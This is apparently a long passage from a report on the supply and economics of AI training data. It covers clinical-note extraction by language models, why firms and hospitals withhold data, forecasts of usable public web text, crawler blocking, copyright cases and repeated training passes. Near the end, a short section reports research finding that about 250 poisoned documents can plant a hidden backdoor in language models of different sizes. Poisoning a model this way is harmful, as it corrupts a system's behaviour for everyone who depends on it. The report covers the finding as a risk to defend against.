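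### What language models have changed

In the magazine survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation believed AI agents could solve its data-quality problems. The best evidence on AI's ability to do this comes from hospitals, where researchers have tested whether language models can turn doctors' notes into usable records.

Chen and colleagues gave 12 models the latest clinic note for each of 100 patients with scarring or inflammation of the lungs. The models answered ten yes-or-no questions about each note, such as whether the patient had been in hospital with breathing problems. Three specialists answered the same questions separately and then agreed on a reference answer. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, matched the reference 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the specialists' own first answers. Seven of the 12 models did about as well as the specialists. Asking one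 question about one note cost between less than $0.001 and $0.11, depending on the model.

The models answered simple questions poorly, so a physician spent several rounds adding rules on what should count as a yes, using notes from ten other patients. The models did worst, at 80% to 90%, on whether a patient's breathing symptoms had progressed. The notes were most contradictory on that question, and the specialists disagreed more on it too.

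Far and colleagues had the narrower task of finding liver-scan readings that doctors had typed into their notes. GPT-4o found the correct peak stiffness value for 99.3% of 149 patients. Extracting one value from one note cost about $0.012, and the models processed more than 1,000 notes an hour, fifty times the manual rate.

Results are worse when the answer is spread over many documents. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 304,199 reports about 5,939 cancer patients in North Carolina. The models filled in eight fields of a cancer registry, a job that takes human registrars several hours per case. On fields such as the cancer's stage, the best models had F1 scores of about 0.8, where F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. They got the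 exact dates of diagnosis and treatment right only about 55% of the time, or 85% counting errors of up to 30 days as correct.

Real use could be harder still. Fuchs and colleagues narrowed down 1.7 million reports partly by keeping those written around each patient's date of diagnosis, which they took from the finished registry. A hospital with an unprocessed archive would not have that date.

People may extract data from records faster and more accurately with a model's help. Neuse and colleagues had four clinicians and trainees fill in a research database on bowel disease. They took a median of 9.4 minutes per patient when they read the charts themselves, and 68% of their entries matched the reference answers. When they instead checked and corrected a model's entries, they took 3.6 minutes and 89% matched. The software showed the passage behind each of the model's entries, so the database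 also had a record of where its values came from.

Language models have removed much of the difficulty of unstructured text, and they handle varying names for the same disease well. They have also eased one privacy problem, because a hospital can run a capable model on its own computers. *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* describes a small open model that matched a human annotator on four sets of medical reports while running on desktop-grade hardware. But the hospital still needs permission to use the records for a new purpose, and somebody has to know that an archive exists before a model can read it. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes than those in these studies, which are all from 2025 or earlier, but they still can't recover dates missing from the records.

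The hospital with 100,000 notes can now redo its calculation with the price that Far and colleagues reported. This version adds a manual check of 2,000 notes and leaves the other costs as they were:

| Cost | By hand | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the notes | $250,000 | $1,200 |
| Checking 2,000 notes by hand | None | $5,000 |
| Linking to admissions | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Legal and ethical review | $20,000 | $20,000 |
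| Total | $330,000 | $86,200 |
| Chance of a $1 million finding needed to break even | 33% | 8.6% |

With a 10% chance of success, the project is now barely worth doing. Linking and review make up 93% of the remaining cost. With a 5% chance, the hospital would still be right to leave the notes unanalysed, even if running the model were free.

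## Why do organisations not share or sell their data?

A hospital's old notes may not be worth its time to analyse, but they could still be valuable to a developer who combines them with records from a thousand other hospitals. Many organisations neither share nor sell such data. Some fear helping their competitors. Others might sell but can't get a good price, because data is easy to copy and hard for buyers to judge before they buy it.

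### The value of wide use

Data is a nonrival good, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up. For example, any number of companies can train a model on the same million X-rays. Letting one more company use them costs almost nothing, so the potential gain from sharing them widely is large.

The standard economic model of this gain comes from Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, a working paper that the American Economic Review published in revised form in 2020. The firms in the model make competing products, such as different brands of self-driving car, and every sale generates data. A firm's output is

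Y = D^η × W

where W is its number of workers and D is the data it can use. The exponent η sets how much data matters. Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.06 in their main example, so doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4%. The data comes from two sources:

D = a × x × Y + (1 − a) × s × N × Y

The first term is the firm's own data, of which it uses a share x. The second is data from the other firms, where N is the number of firms and s is the share of its data each sells. The constant a sets how much a firm's own data counts relative to other firms' data. Since only the second term grows with N, a firm in a large economy can learn far more from other firms' data than from its own.

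Firms hold back data because the more of a firm's data its rivals have, the more likely one of them is to replace it. In the main example in Jones and Tonetti's *Consumers should own their data*, a firm that sold all its data could expect to survive for about five years. Each firm therefore sells data only until the extra revenue no longer covers the extra risk. This is less than would be best for society, they explain, because the knowledge of how to make a product survives when a new firm takes over.

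The working paper compares four arrangements. It measures welfare by how much people consume, with a deduction for lost privacy:

| Who controls the data | Share of its own data a firm uses | Share that other firms can use | Welfare, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner who maximises welfare | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
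| Firms, with data sales banned | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

The planner stops at 56% because consumers in the model dislike having their data spread around. Consumers who own their data come close to this level because they consider their own privacy but also want to sell to as many firms as possible. Firms ignore their customers' privacy and share little with each other. The gap is similar in the published version (American Economic Association, 2020), where firms sell only 25% of the data that consumers would choose to sell.

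The very low figure for a ban on sales depends on the size of the imagined economy, which has about 87,000 firms. If each firm sells 13% of its data, every firm has roughly 11,000 times as much data per unit of its own output as it would have alone. Under the formula, this raises its output by about 80%. With ten firms, the same 13% would raise output by only about 5%.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that every firm's data is equally useful to every other firm, although a bakery would learn little from an airline's data. They say the model may better suit a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, and that its numbers are illustrative.

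The case for consumer ownership rests on another assumption, that consumers can't promise their data to only one firm. But a carmaker could offer buyers a discount in return for exclusive rights to their driving data. If courts enforced those contracts, customers would legally own their data, but the carmaker would still hoard it. In the model, consumer ownership did better than firm ownership for most of the values that Jones and Tonetti tried for privacy concerns and a firm's risk of being replaced. Where firm ownership did better, the difference was under 1%.

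### Selling something that is easy to copy

Even a firm with no competitors to fear may struggle to sell its data. The economist Kenneth Arrow described one difficulty in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, Arrow wrote, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Suppose a geologist offers to sell a mining company the location of a copper deposit. The company can't judge the offer without knowing the location, and once it knows, it has no need to pay.

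Arrow suggested that buyers might instead pay the average past value of similar information. But then anyone with unusually good information would get too little for it and might prefer to keep it.

The paradox is weaker for a large dataset than for a single fact. A hospital can show a developer 1,000 of its million scans without giving away the rest. But a small sample may include no scans of the rare diseases the developer most wants, and the developer may not find out whether the data improves a model until after training on it.

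Arrow also noted that any one buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information cheaply. This copy problem is central to Trask and Strahm's argument for new data-sharing technology. They write that an owner who sells data is selling a copy, so supply rises, the price falls and "every customer becomes a competitor". A buyer who needs the data for one purpose can also use it for many others, and the seller is unlikely to be paid for all of them. Trask and Strahm think this is why even the largest technology companies tend to use their data internally instead of selling it.

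Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020) calculated in *Reselling Information* how far the price would fall if buyers could resell the information. In their simplest example, one seller has information worth 1 to each of two buyers. If the buyers can't resell it, each pays one half after bargaining, so the seller earns 1 in total.

Now suppose the two buyers can resell the information. Once the first buyer has it, the second can buy it from either of two sellers. A seller who holds out for a better price may lose the sale to the other, while the buyer loses only a little time by waiting, so the price falls almost to zero. Both buyers expect this, so neither wants to buy first, and the price of the first sale falls almost to zero as well.

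The seller can earn more by refusing to deal with one buyer until the other has bought. The first buyer then gains nothing by waiting and pays one half, but the seller still earns almost nothing from the second sale.

Ali and colleagues also found that the seller can earn nearly the full amount by collecting payment before releasing any information. The seller first offers a single token with no value of its own. Whoever buys it can wait and get the information almost free later, while the buyer without a token has to go first and pay one half. The token therefore sells for about one half, because it lets its holder avoid going first. The scheme needs no contracts, but buyers must be willing to pay for information they haven't received.

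Real data markets work better than these models suggest. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025), in *Data sales and data dilution*, collected details of more than 3,000 data products on Datarade, an online marketplace. They note that most data contracts forbid the buyer to resell. They think the harder problem is that sellers can't credibly promise not to sell the same data to the buyer's rivals. Buyers pay less because a seller could rename the dataset, combine some of its columns or add a little noise, and the buyer would struggle to prove in court that it was the same data.

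Subscriptions discourage sellers from supplying too many of their customers' rivals, because sellers who do so can expect existing customers to pay less at the next renewal. More than 80% of the products on Datarade were available by subscription and 64% for a one-time fee, with many sellers offering both.

These figures count against the claim by Trask and Strahm that information markets are simply "failed markets". But they cover only data that somebody offered for sale, so they don't measure how much stays off the market. Subscriptions may also work less well for training AI, because a developer who cancels keeps the model already trained on the data.

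### Three firms and a holdout

A firm's decision to sell can also depend on what other firms do. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gives an example in a 2026 essay about a future in which AI could learn most jobs if companies supplied the data. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp make up the whole sandwich industry, and each earns $1 a year. An AI company wants to buy the data that gives each firm its advantage.

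| Firms that sell | Industry profit per year | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | $1 each |
| Two | $5 | $4 to the holdout, $1 to the two sellers together |
| All three | $9 | $3 each, if they split it equally |

The holdout does so well because its data is the only part of the industry's knowledge the AI company still lacks. No two firms want to sell without the third, since their combined income would fall from $2 to $1. If all three agree to sell, at least one gets $3 or less and could earn $4 by pulling out. Persuading everyone to stay would take at least $4 each, or $12 in total, but the industry makes only $9. An equal split would leave all three better off than no deal, but they may never agree to one.

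The AI company might avoid this problem by making an offer that takes effect only if all three firms accept. A firm that refused would then be left with its original $1, so it would have reason to accept $3. Such an offer would be hard to arrange in an industry with hundreds of firms, because any one of them could block it. Davidson is unsure how realistic the example is, and the $4 for the holdout is an assumption.

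Davidson doesn't expect refusals of this kind to last. If AI trained on a company's data can create much more value across the economy than the company could by itself, the AI developer can afford to pay more than the company's expected future profits. Some chief executives might still refuse because they want to run their own business, or because they overestimate what their data is worth.

Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals. The AI company would train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use the model, so the firm would keep its advantage over competitors. Davidson concedes that firms may not trust the AI company to keep the agreement, and that their employees may resist training their own replacements. Privacy law may also delay some uses of customer data, though Davidson doubts that it is a strong barrier, because companies already give sensitive data to cloud providers.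 Davidson also concedes that companies run by people are often slow to adopt new technology, but argues that holding out in a competitive industry would become very hard once one firm had adopted AI.

Distrust already affects how AI companies sell their products. According to Davidson, they now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Technical methods that let a developer train on data without receiving a copy might reassure some of these customers.

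Exclusive deals would also give up much of the benefit of data being nonrival. A model trained only on Bread Corp's records learns nothing from Butter Corp's. The same limit applies in Jones and Tonetti's economic model when data sales are banned. Davidson accepts that learning would be slower than if firms pooled their data. Such deals could make AI more useful inside each firm without improving the general models that everyone else uses.

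### When people share too much

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Too Much Data* that individuals share too much data with online platforms, in contrast to the argument so far that organisations share too little. One person's data often reveals facts about others. For example, a man who sends his DNA to a testing company also discloses a good deal about his sister, and he may not take her wishes into account.

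Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a platform and two users whose data is closely correlated. The platform values full information about each user at 1. User 1 values her privacy at one half, and User 2 values hers at v.

User 1 is willing to sell her data because the platform can offer her more than her privacy is worth to her. The platform can infer almost everything about User 2 from that data, so User 2 has hardly any privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. But the platform can also infer information about User 1 from User 2's data, so User 1 can't charge much either. The platform gets both users' data at a price close to zero.

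Suppose v is 3. The platform gains 2 and the users together lose privacy worth 3.5, so society is worse off by 1.5. Everyone but the platform would have been better off with the market closed. Someone who looked only at the price would conclude that neither user cared about privacy. If v is 1 or less, the sale is efficient, because the platform values the information at least as much as either user values her privacy, but it is still unfair to the users in that the platform takes nearly all the gain.

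Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. A tax tailored to each person would work in theory, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider it impractical. They propose a trusted intermediary that would transform each user's data to remove what it reveals about other people, whereas anonymisation hides who shared the data. Google and Microsoft helped fund the research, although its findings are unfavourable to large platforms.

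Acemoglu and colleagues study people selling data to platforms, while the finding on hoarding concerns firms withholding data from each other, so the two findings are compatible. A platform might obtain records too cheaply from its users and then be too unwilling to share those same records with its rivals.

The two models conflict over the remedy. Jones and Tonetti want consumers to own their data, and expect them to weigh their own privacy against the money. But if each sale also exposes other people, consumers will sell too readily, and consumer ownership will achieve less than 99.5% of the ideal outcome.

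The spillovers also mean that some data silos are useful. A company that refuses to pass on its customers' messages may care only about its profits, but its refusal also protects the people those customers wrote about. This benefit doesn't apply to data that reveals nothing about anybody, such as temperature readings from a steel furnace.

### Health care

Hospitals have most of these reasons not to share data, as well as some legal ones. Under the US health privacy law, HIPAA, a hospital can use identifiable records for treatment and billing, but an outside researcher generally needs each patient's written permission, a waiver from a review board, or records with identifying details removed. If shared records leak, the hospital may face fines and lawsuits, and patients may become less frank with their doctors. Most of the benefit of a better diagnostic model would go to its developer and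 to patients elsewhere.

The best evidence on willingness to share comes from medical researchers, who often state in print that others can have their data on request. Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, e-mailed 419 researchers who had made this offer in clinical journals. Only 137 replied, and 43 said they were able and willing to share. Those 43 were 31% of the researchers who replied and about 10% of everyone asked. According to the abstract, the 31% "ultimately provided access", but the team never asked anybody to send data.

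People who ask for a study's data rarely get it. Gabelica and colleagues (2022), quoted in metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?*, requested the data behind 1,792 manuscripts whose authors had promised to share it, and received it for 6.8%. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* reports requests for data from 130 trials, most of which came with no promise to share, and data was obtained for four.

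Medicine seems to be worse at sharing data than other fields. *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines* reports that authors supplied data in 39.4% of cases on average, ranging from 27.9% to 56.1% across fields. They were more likely to refuse when the data was complex.

Journal rules have had more effect on what researchers say about sharing data than on whether they share it. In the cardiology journals that Archer and colleagues studied, 90% of articles included a data-sharing statement when the journal required one, compared with 6% when it had no policy. The surgical study obtained data from two of 65 trials published before medical journal editors adopted a policy on such statements, and from two of 65 published afterwards. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* cites an analysis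 of 7,750 biomedical papers from 2015 to 2020, in which researchers pledged to make all their data public in 9% of papers and did so in 3%.

Law and ethics explain some of the refusals. Of the 119 teams whose surgical trials had no sharing statement, 11 declined to share their data. Five of them said they lacked ethics approval, three didn't understand the project, two were already sharing their data with another group, and one had no time. Another four teams agreed but never sent anything. The reasons are unknown for the 100 teams that didn't answer, which may have had legal concerns or simply missed the request.

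Preparing data for a stranger takes work and brings a researcher little benefit. Sharing it also lets others check published results, and they may find mistakes. Archer and colleagues cite a survey in which more than two thirds of researchers said they would be willing to share if funders helped to pay for storage. However, researchers have a record of breaking promises to share data, which is a reason to discount such answers.

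These studies are only a rough guide to how hospitals would treat AI developers. A developer can offer money, which might get more replies than a colleague's e-mail does. But a hospital's managers have more to lose from a leak than a single research team does, and payment wouldn't supply the patients' consent or the ethics approval that some of the surgical teams lacked.

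## How much usable public text is left for training?

AI developers built their language models mainly from web pages that they could copy without asking anyone. The best-known estimate of how much of this text exists comes from the Epoch AI study by Villalobos and colleagues, published in 2022 and heavily revised in 2024. In the revised version, they estimate that roughly 300 trillion tokens are usable and forecast that the largest training runs will need all of them by about 2028.

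### Counting the web

The estimate begins with the data stock, all the text that exists at one time. Villalobos and colleagues treated Google's search index as a stand-in for the public web and calculated:

stock = pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte

Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so researchers used an established method to estimate it at about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. In Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, the average page held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and the researchers settled on 7,000. This excludes the code that tells a browser how to display the page, which makes the full file 10 to 20 times larger. A token takes up about 4 bytes.

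Multiplying these numbers gives about 440 trillion tokens. The study's median is higher, at 510 trillion, probably because it drew each input from a range, and the range for the number of pages extends much further above the estimate than below it. The 95% interval for the total is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

As a check on its count of web pages, the study also used the user statistics of large platforms to estimate that people put between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens online in 2024. Adding up the yearly estimates gives about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. That total is only an upper bound because it includes text that search engines can't reach, such as private messages.

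Much of the indexed web is not useful for training. The study's estimate that 10% to 40% is usable is based on a few filtering experiments with different results on how much to discard. In one, filtering removed about 30% of the text. In another, the best model was trained on only a tenth of the original crawl.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Published experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size, but the study capped the gain at five times because the highest values would require a very inefficient number of passes. The table shows the effect of these two adjustments. The middle column uses values within the study's ranges that come close to its published result.

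| Trillions of tokens | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 130 | 510 | 2,100 |
| Good enough to use (10%, 20%, 40%) | 13 | 102 | 840 |
| With repetition (3, 3 and 5 times) | 39 | 306 | 4,200 |

The highest result is about a hundred times the lowest. The study's 90% interval is narrower, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

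The middle estimate of 300 trillion tokens therefore counts each good page several times. The distinct text behind it is nearer 100 trillion tokens. Tramel (2026), in slides for a talk on synthetic data, puts the useful number of passes over the same text at about four for ordinary models and only two for mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now use and which run only a fraction of their parameters on each token. If developers made only two passes and the second were worth as much as the first, the estimate would fall to about 200 trillion.

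New writing adds little to the stock of public text. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year, since the number of internet users grows by only 2% to 4% a year and old pages keep disappearing. If the web grew by 20% a year for a decade instead of 10%, the stock would end up about 2.5 times as large, but roughly one more year of growth in training sets would use up the difference.

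Paying people to write more would not help much either. By the study's calculation, 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### When would one model need all of it?

The forecast compares this stock with the largest training sets. Among about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, dataset size grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The largest datasets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that growth rate, a 15-trillion-token dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in 3.4 years, in late 2027, and a 10-trillion-token one would take 3.9 years, until 2028.

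A second projection starts from computing power. Training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations, is about 6 × N × D, and the rule that DeepMind tested with Chinchilla comes to about 20 tokens (D) per parameter (N), so N is D/20. Substituting this gives

D = √(20 × C / 6)

A training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 408 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues expected runs of that size in 2028. They gave the two projections equal weight, and their median date is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

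Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule calls for, because a smaller model costs less to run once it has millions of users. A developer who uses five times as many tokens per parameter needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much data for the same compute. According to Villalobos and colleagues, that would bring the date forward to 2027. Using a hundred times as many tokens per parameter would take ten times as much data and bring the date forward to 2025.

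The forecast estimates when developers will no longer be able to make a training set larger by adding more public human text. Training does not use text up, so the next model can learn from the same pages, although people often describe the forecast as the point when data runs out. Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*, for example, uses the 2026–2032 window to suggest that AI "may be running on finite fuel". Whether progress would slow at that point depends on the substitutes for new public text.

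The study's forecast also warrants some caution because it has changed before. In the 2022 version, Epoch projected that developers would use up high-quality text around the middle of 2024, with a 90% interval of 2023.5 to 2025.7. It then estimated the stock at only about 10 trillion tokens, because the researchers assumed that about half of good training data had to be books, papers and other curated text. Villalobos and colleagues explain that later experiments showed carefully filtered web pages worked better than curated collections. This raised the estimated stock about fivefold, and allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. The projected date moved by four years although the web had hardly changed, and better filtering could move it again.

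### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026 there is enough evidence to check the first part of the forecast. Epoch AI's table of models and their training data runs to August 2025. The largest training set a developer had announced by then was 36 trillion tokens, for Alibaba's Qwen 3 in April 2025. Meta's Llama 4 models, from the same month, used 30 trillion.

The 2026 totals are only a little higher. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens. *LongCat 2.0*, a description of a model from the Chinese company Meituan, reports more than 35 trillion. The largest total is for Inkling, an open model that the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) dates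 the model's release to 15 July.

The table compares these totals with growth of 2.4 times a year from each end of the 2024 range.

| Year | Projected from 10 trillion | Projected from 15 trillion | Largest total stated by a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 trillion | 15 trillion | 18 trillion (Qwen 2.5) |
| 2025 | 24 trillion | 36 trillion | 36 trillion (Qwen 3) |
| 2026 | 58 trillion | 86 trillion | 45 trillion (Inkling) |

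The record training set size doubled between 2024 and 2025, in line with the trend, but rose by only a quarter in the following year. If growth returned to the trend of 2.4 times a year from 45 trillion tokens, training sets would reach 300 trillion in late 2028. If it stayed at a quarter a year, they would reach that size in about 2035.

Epoch AI's own figures for past dataset growth vary. Its page with the table of models gives 3.7 times a year, while *AI in 2030*, a later Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives 2.7. Both are averages over many years, including the period when datasets grew from about a billion tokens to more than a trillion, so a slowdown in the last twelve months would barely change them.

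In the table, Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. This seems to contradict the slowdown. The page does not explain the number, and OpenAI said only that the dataset had trillions of tokens. Dividing the table's estimate of training compute by six times the number of parameters the model uses per token gives about the same figure. If Epoch AI calculated it that way, the figure includes every repeated pass over the same text and shows little about how much distinct text OpenAI had.

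A bigger weakness is that the developers of the strongest models publish no training data totals. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra for this reason. Disclosure has since got worse among open developers too. Alibaba held the 2025 record, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training data of its latest large model as undisclosed.

The models with known totals also took fairly little compute to train. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them on each token, so its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1, from 2024, took more than three times that, according to Epoch AI's table. The forecast was about the largest training runs in the world, and a company with ten times the compute may well have used more data. The public record is therefore good evidence that open developers have slowed down, but weak evidence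 about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Some of these totals also include a lot of synthetic text, as K2-Horizon's did. According to Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B*, more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, an open American model, were synthetic, which leaves less than 9 trillion from other sources. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* records that Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024 and said that none of them were synthetic data from other language models. The newer Trinity Large was therefore trained on less human writing than Llama 3.1, despite its larger total.

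Inkling's 45 trillion can't be split up this way because Thinking Machines Lab says the data was public, third-party or synthetic but doesn't say how much of it was each. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's separate document on training data.

The forecast also mixes two ways of counting text. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) explains that Epoch AI's dataset sizes are meant to count unique data points, so a page used four times in training counts once. The stock of 300 trillion tokens, however, includes repeats. If both figures count only unique text, the limit is about 100 trillion tokens, and the original trend would have reached it in 2026 or early 2027. Developers rarely say whether their announced totals include repeats.

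Epoch AI still expects that training runs could use all public human text before 2030. It doesn't expect this to stop models from growing, because developers can turn to synthetic data or to images, sound and video, which it says might increase the public stock tenfold or more. This is much more optimistic than the 2024 study, which put images at 300 trillion tokens and video at 1,350 trillion and concluded that they were too small to prevent a shortage. Both estimates of the stock depend on the number of tokens assumed per second of video, which was 30 in the 2024 study.

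### Websites that refuse crawlers

All these estimates assume that developers may take whatever a search engine can find, but website owners have become less willing to allow this. Crawlers are programs that automatically copy web pages. Website owners restrict them mainly through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site each crawler may visit, though compliance is voluntary.

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, tracked how robots.txt files and terms of service changed over several years on about 14,000 web domains. These domains supply text to three widely used training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Some were the domains that contributed the most text, and the rest were a random sample.

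Between 2023 and 2024, website owners used robots.txt to close off at least 5% of all tokens in C4. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. A site's terms often conflicted with its robots.txt file, for example by forbidding crawling that the file allowed.

If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold each year, losing part of the stock of public text changes Epoch AI's forecast of when it will run out only slightly. Losing 5% of the stock brings the date forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% brings it forward by about eight months. If training sets grow by only 25% a year, losing 45% brings the date forward by more than two and a half years.

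Counting tokens understates the loss from blocked crawlers because owners with the best text are more likely to block them. A newspaper with paid reporters has more reason to block crawlers than the owner of an abandoned blog. But new restrictions don't remove old copies, so a developer who saved a news site in 2022 still has those articles and lacks only what the site has published since.

Since the audit, blocking has become easier. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' sites unless the owner allows them. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, whereas Cloudflare's servers refuse to send them the page. The company also started a trial of "pay per crawl", in which a site sets a price that a crawler must pay for each request. Cloudflare sells this service, so it benefits when publishers worry about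 AI.

No blocking system stops every crawler. A month later, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get around such blocks, which Perplexity disputed. Many site owners will also let some crawlers in because they want to appear in search results and AI answers.

### Licences and lawsuits

Some publishers sell access to their text rather than refuse it, which keeps the text in use, but only for companies that can afford a licence. News Corp made a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay *The New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. DeepSeek lists public web pages and data licensed from third parties as its two main sources for pretraining.

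Whether developers need a licence at all is a question for the courts. In the United States it turns mainly on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the market for the original. Three rulings by federal trial judges in 2025 reached different results:

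| Case | Date | What the developer copied | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | February 2025 | Summaries of court decisions, to build a competing legal search tool | Not fair use |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | June 2025 | Books, some bought and some pirated | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta | June 2025 | Pirated books | Fair use, because the authors had shown too little harm to their market |

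The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' material to compete directly with it, and Ross's product was not a generative model. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup found that learning from books in order to write something new was a very different use from selling them. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later but warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model could flood the market with competing books. He thought the authors had made the wrong argument, so another group of authors with better evidence could win.

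Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies, and in September 2025 it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. If an average book has 100,000 words, those books contain about 60 billion tokens, which is 0.4% of a 15-trillion-token training set. At the same price per token, the whole set would cost about $370 billion. The payment was for piracy, not a licence, so it is a poor guide to market prices, but it suggests that a developer could not afford a similar rate for the whole web.

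In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them, which the court treated as copying. The same month, the High Court in London found that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, so the court did not decide whether the training was lawful.

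EU law also gives crawler restrictions more force than they have elsewhere. It allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, and for online material the owner has to do so in a machine-readable form. A robots.txt file may therefore count as a legal refusal in the EU, while American judges have mostly considered how the developer got and used its copy.

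### AI-written and poisoned text

Even text that developers may lawfully copy is harder to trust than it was in 2022, because a growing share of it comes from language models. Two search-marketing firms tried to measure that share in 2025, and their results look very different.

Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 articles from Common Crawl and classed about half of the newest ones as mostly AI-written. The share rose quickly after ChatGPT launched and levelled off from late 2024. Ahrefs checked 900,000 web pages new in April 2025 and found some AI-written text on 74% of them, though only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written. The Ahrefs figure would include a page that a person wrote and then polished with a chatbot, but Graphite's probably would not.

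Both results depend on detectors that make mistakes, and Graphite looked only at articles, which marketers produce in bulk. Both results are also shares of new pages, and most of the stock of text is older. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, between a tenth and a quarter of what they estimate people put online in 2024, but most of it went to individual users who never published it.

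AI-written pages make new human text harder to find, though they don't shrink the existing stock. The web could therefore keep growing while the part that developers want stays the same size. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek's developers filtered their V4 web data to remove "batched auto-generated and templated content". Archived copies from before late 2022 avoid most of the problem but contain nothing about later events. AI-written text isn't always bad for training. Developers produce trillions of tokens of it on purpose, and unlike with AI text from the web, they know which model wrote it and can check it first.

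Deliberate sabotage is a separate danger. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden flaw in a language model. The number was nearly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

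On this evidence, diluting bad documents in a larger training set gives little protection. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would have made large models safer. The experiment used a harmless flaw that only made the model produce gibberish, and the researchers did not establish whether the same holds for much larger models or more dangerous behaviour. But anyone can publish 250 web pages, and a developer who collects billions of pages can't read them all.

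## Can models keep improving on a fixed supply of human data?

Developers who have collected all the good public text can still improve their models in four ways. They can train a model on the same text again, change the training method so that it learns more from each token, have a model rewrite the text, or train it on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers often express the benefit as an equivalent amount of new text. A method with a data-efficiency gain of 2 does as well as ordinary training on twice as much data.

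### Training on the same text again

Repetition works because a model doesn't learn everything from a text in one pass. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known measurements, from more than 400 trained models. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens of web text, while an identical model made a single pass over 178 billion. The loss was only 0.5% higher for the model trained on repeated text.

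Later passes add less. To describe this, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the basic scaling law with an effective number of training tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. They estimated R* at about 15, which gives these results:

| Passes over the same text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
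|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the dataset |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
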